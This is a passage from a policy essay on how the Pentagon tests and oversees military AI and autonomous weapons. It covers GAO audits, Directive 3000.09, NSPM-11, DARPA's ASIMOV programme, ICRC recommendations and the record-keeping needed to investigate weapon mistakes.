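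The average doesn't show the loss of expertise. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the knowledge to oversee some programmes. Military Times reports that staff pointed specifically to electronic warfare. The shortage matters for adaptive jammers because outsiders can't see the test results and have to rely on officials who can. The office also closed a directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies, though it set up new units for cyber and space.

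GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Hegseth has defended the wider policy by saying that the Pentagon means to accept more risk when buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. His argument has some force, since troops who wait years for a useful weapon are also in danger. But cutting tests reduces operational risk only if the weapons work, and the Pentagon needs tests to find out whether they do.

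Demand for testing will probably grow. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### An audit of ten AI projects

GAO has also looked at how the Pentagon builds military AI. In a report of October 2026, it surveyed officials on ten projects, including software that identifies targets and processes surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

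- Six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations.
- Four said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, which date from a 2021 memo.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment.

The three officials who did not know about monitoring are more worrying than the six who have found risks. A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so finding them is not necessarily a bad sign. But if nobody monitors a system in service, nobody will record its failures, and the record will make fielded systems look more reliable than they are.

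Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a share of anywhere from 7% to 65% across all projects.

The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define the oversight body's duties more clearly. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. According to GAO, its older recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce was also still open in September 2025.

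### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 version. It requires realistic testing, including against an opponent who adapts, and more testing after changes to a system. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use.

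The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government said in 2016 that it had left this wording vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out was absent from the 2012 version. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

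The exemptions from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would cover many jammers. A jammer that learns during a mission could therefore be fielded with less senior scrutiny than an autonomous missile, even though the jammer's mistakes could get a crew killed.

The 2023 directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles to weapons. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Traceable* means the relevant staff understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. *Reliable* means a system has clearly defined uses and is tested for those uses throughout its life. The principles set no maximum error rate, so a system could satisfy them and still fail too often for a particular mission.

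On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability much as an engineer would, and controllability as people's ability to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum calls for testing but does not list explainability among the required properties.

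Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires programmers to record the models, versions and important datasets they use when they write or test software with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

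| Text | Main demands | Closest it comes to demanding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic tests, senior review, human judgement | Trained operators must find the controls and displays easy to understand |
| AI principles (2020) | Defined uses, lifelong testing, auditable documents | Staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Testing; reliable, robust, steerable and controllable systems | People must be able to monitor what a system does |
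| Software guidance (2026) | Code review, security tests, records of models and data | People must be able to trace AI-made parts |
| Senate committee draft (June 2026) | Testing, human supervision, fail-safes, incident records | Weapons must record the logic of target selection |

None of the rules in force requires a weapon to give reasons for each decision. A display of the weapon's mode, target and remaining fuel could be easy to understand without showing why the weapon chose that target. The Senate draft comes closest to requiring reasons, but its word "logic" could mean anything from a copy of the software to a sentence written for a commander.

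The draft would also create a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. To calculate a failure rate, the Pentagon would have to record successful uses as well, since twelve near misses in 100 missions would be much more alarming than twelve in 100,000. The draft gives DOT&E the job of making sure that autonomous weapons work against opponents who adapt. In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

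### Measuring ethical difficulty

A failure rate also depends on which missions the testers choose. DARPA's ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

In an invented example, a drone has to decide whether it may attack a tank. It decides correctly 95% of the time when the tank is alone in a desert, but only 60% of the time when the tank is beside a hospital. The drone scores 90% if the testers use six desert scenarios for every hospital one, and 77.5% if they use equal numbers. A measure of difficulty would let an officer see that the first test was easier and ask for the hospital score separately.

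But someone has to decide which scenarios are difficult and which answers are right, and good officers may disagree, as in DARPA's research on battlefield triage. A high score would then show that the system agrees with the people who wrote the test, and a lawyer or an officer from another country might have marked it differently.

### What should be enough to use a weapon?

Hegseth argued for speed in January 2026, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A rival with working drones would be dangerous to an army still waiting for its own. The best reply is that an opponent can exploit a fault that nobody has looked for, as the attacks on image classifiers showed, so an army that skips tests may get its drones sooner but be unable to rely on them.

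The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC is asking for an explanation of a weapon's effects rather than of every calculation in its network. An officer might explain that a missile will attack only large warships inside a certain area without knowing how its software recognises one.

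Defenders of the American approach can reply that testing already establishes what a weapon will do, and that the right amount of human control varies. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship leaves little time for judgement, while a drone searching a city may leave plenty. This variation is a good argument against one fixed rule for every weapon. The point about testing is less convincing for a learned system in conditions the testers never tried, and the ICRC is worried about this kind of unpredictability.

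Campaigners want outside scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews under the directive, limits on waivers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons. In June 2026, the campaign group EPIC accused the president's memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The government can answer that the memorandum requires testing and holds commanders accountable, and that publishing a weapon's faults would help the enemy. But it could publish the number of reviews and waivers without revealing any weapon's weaknesses.

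Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that weapons that keep learning in service will be hard to predict and explain, and so leave an "accountability gap" after a mistake. If a weapon hits a civilian car, it may have changed since it passed its tests, so the commander can blame the software and the supplier can blame the battlefield data.

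In many cases, investigators seem to need mainly records. They can judge a commander by what he ordered, what the tests had shown and what warnings he received, whether or not the weapon's software produces explanations. For example, a commander who sent a drone into snow after reading that it failed there is at fault, and investigators would not need a heat map to establish that.

Explanations matter more when the supplier may be to blame. Suppose a drone hits a bus because its network had learned to recognise army trucks by the muddy roads in its training photographs. Investigators would want to know whether the supplier could have found this fault beforehand. If they have the drone's images and the exact version of its software, they can edit out the mud and see whether the network still identifies the bus as an army truck. They might also need the same type of processor, since a different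 one changed the outcome of some of Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfights.

A good record lets investigators work out an explanation later and test it. An explanation stored without the data behind it would be much less useful, because it might be wrong and nobody could check. A weapon that keeps learning would also have to save each new version of its software, or investigators might examine a different version from the one that made the mistake.

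However, the records may not survive. A missile destroys its memory when it hits, so its owners keep only what it transmitted in flight. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary describes a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. It had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If they were right, the drone could not have sent its owners a record of why it attacked, and Ukraine had whatever remained in its memory.
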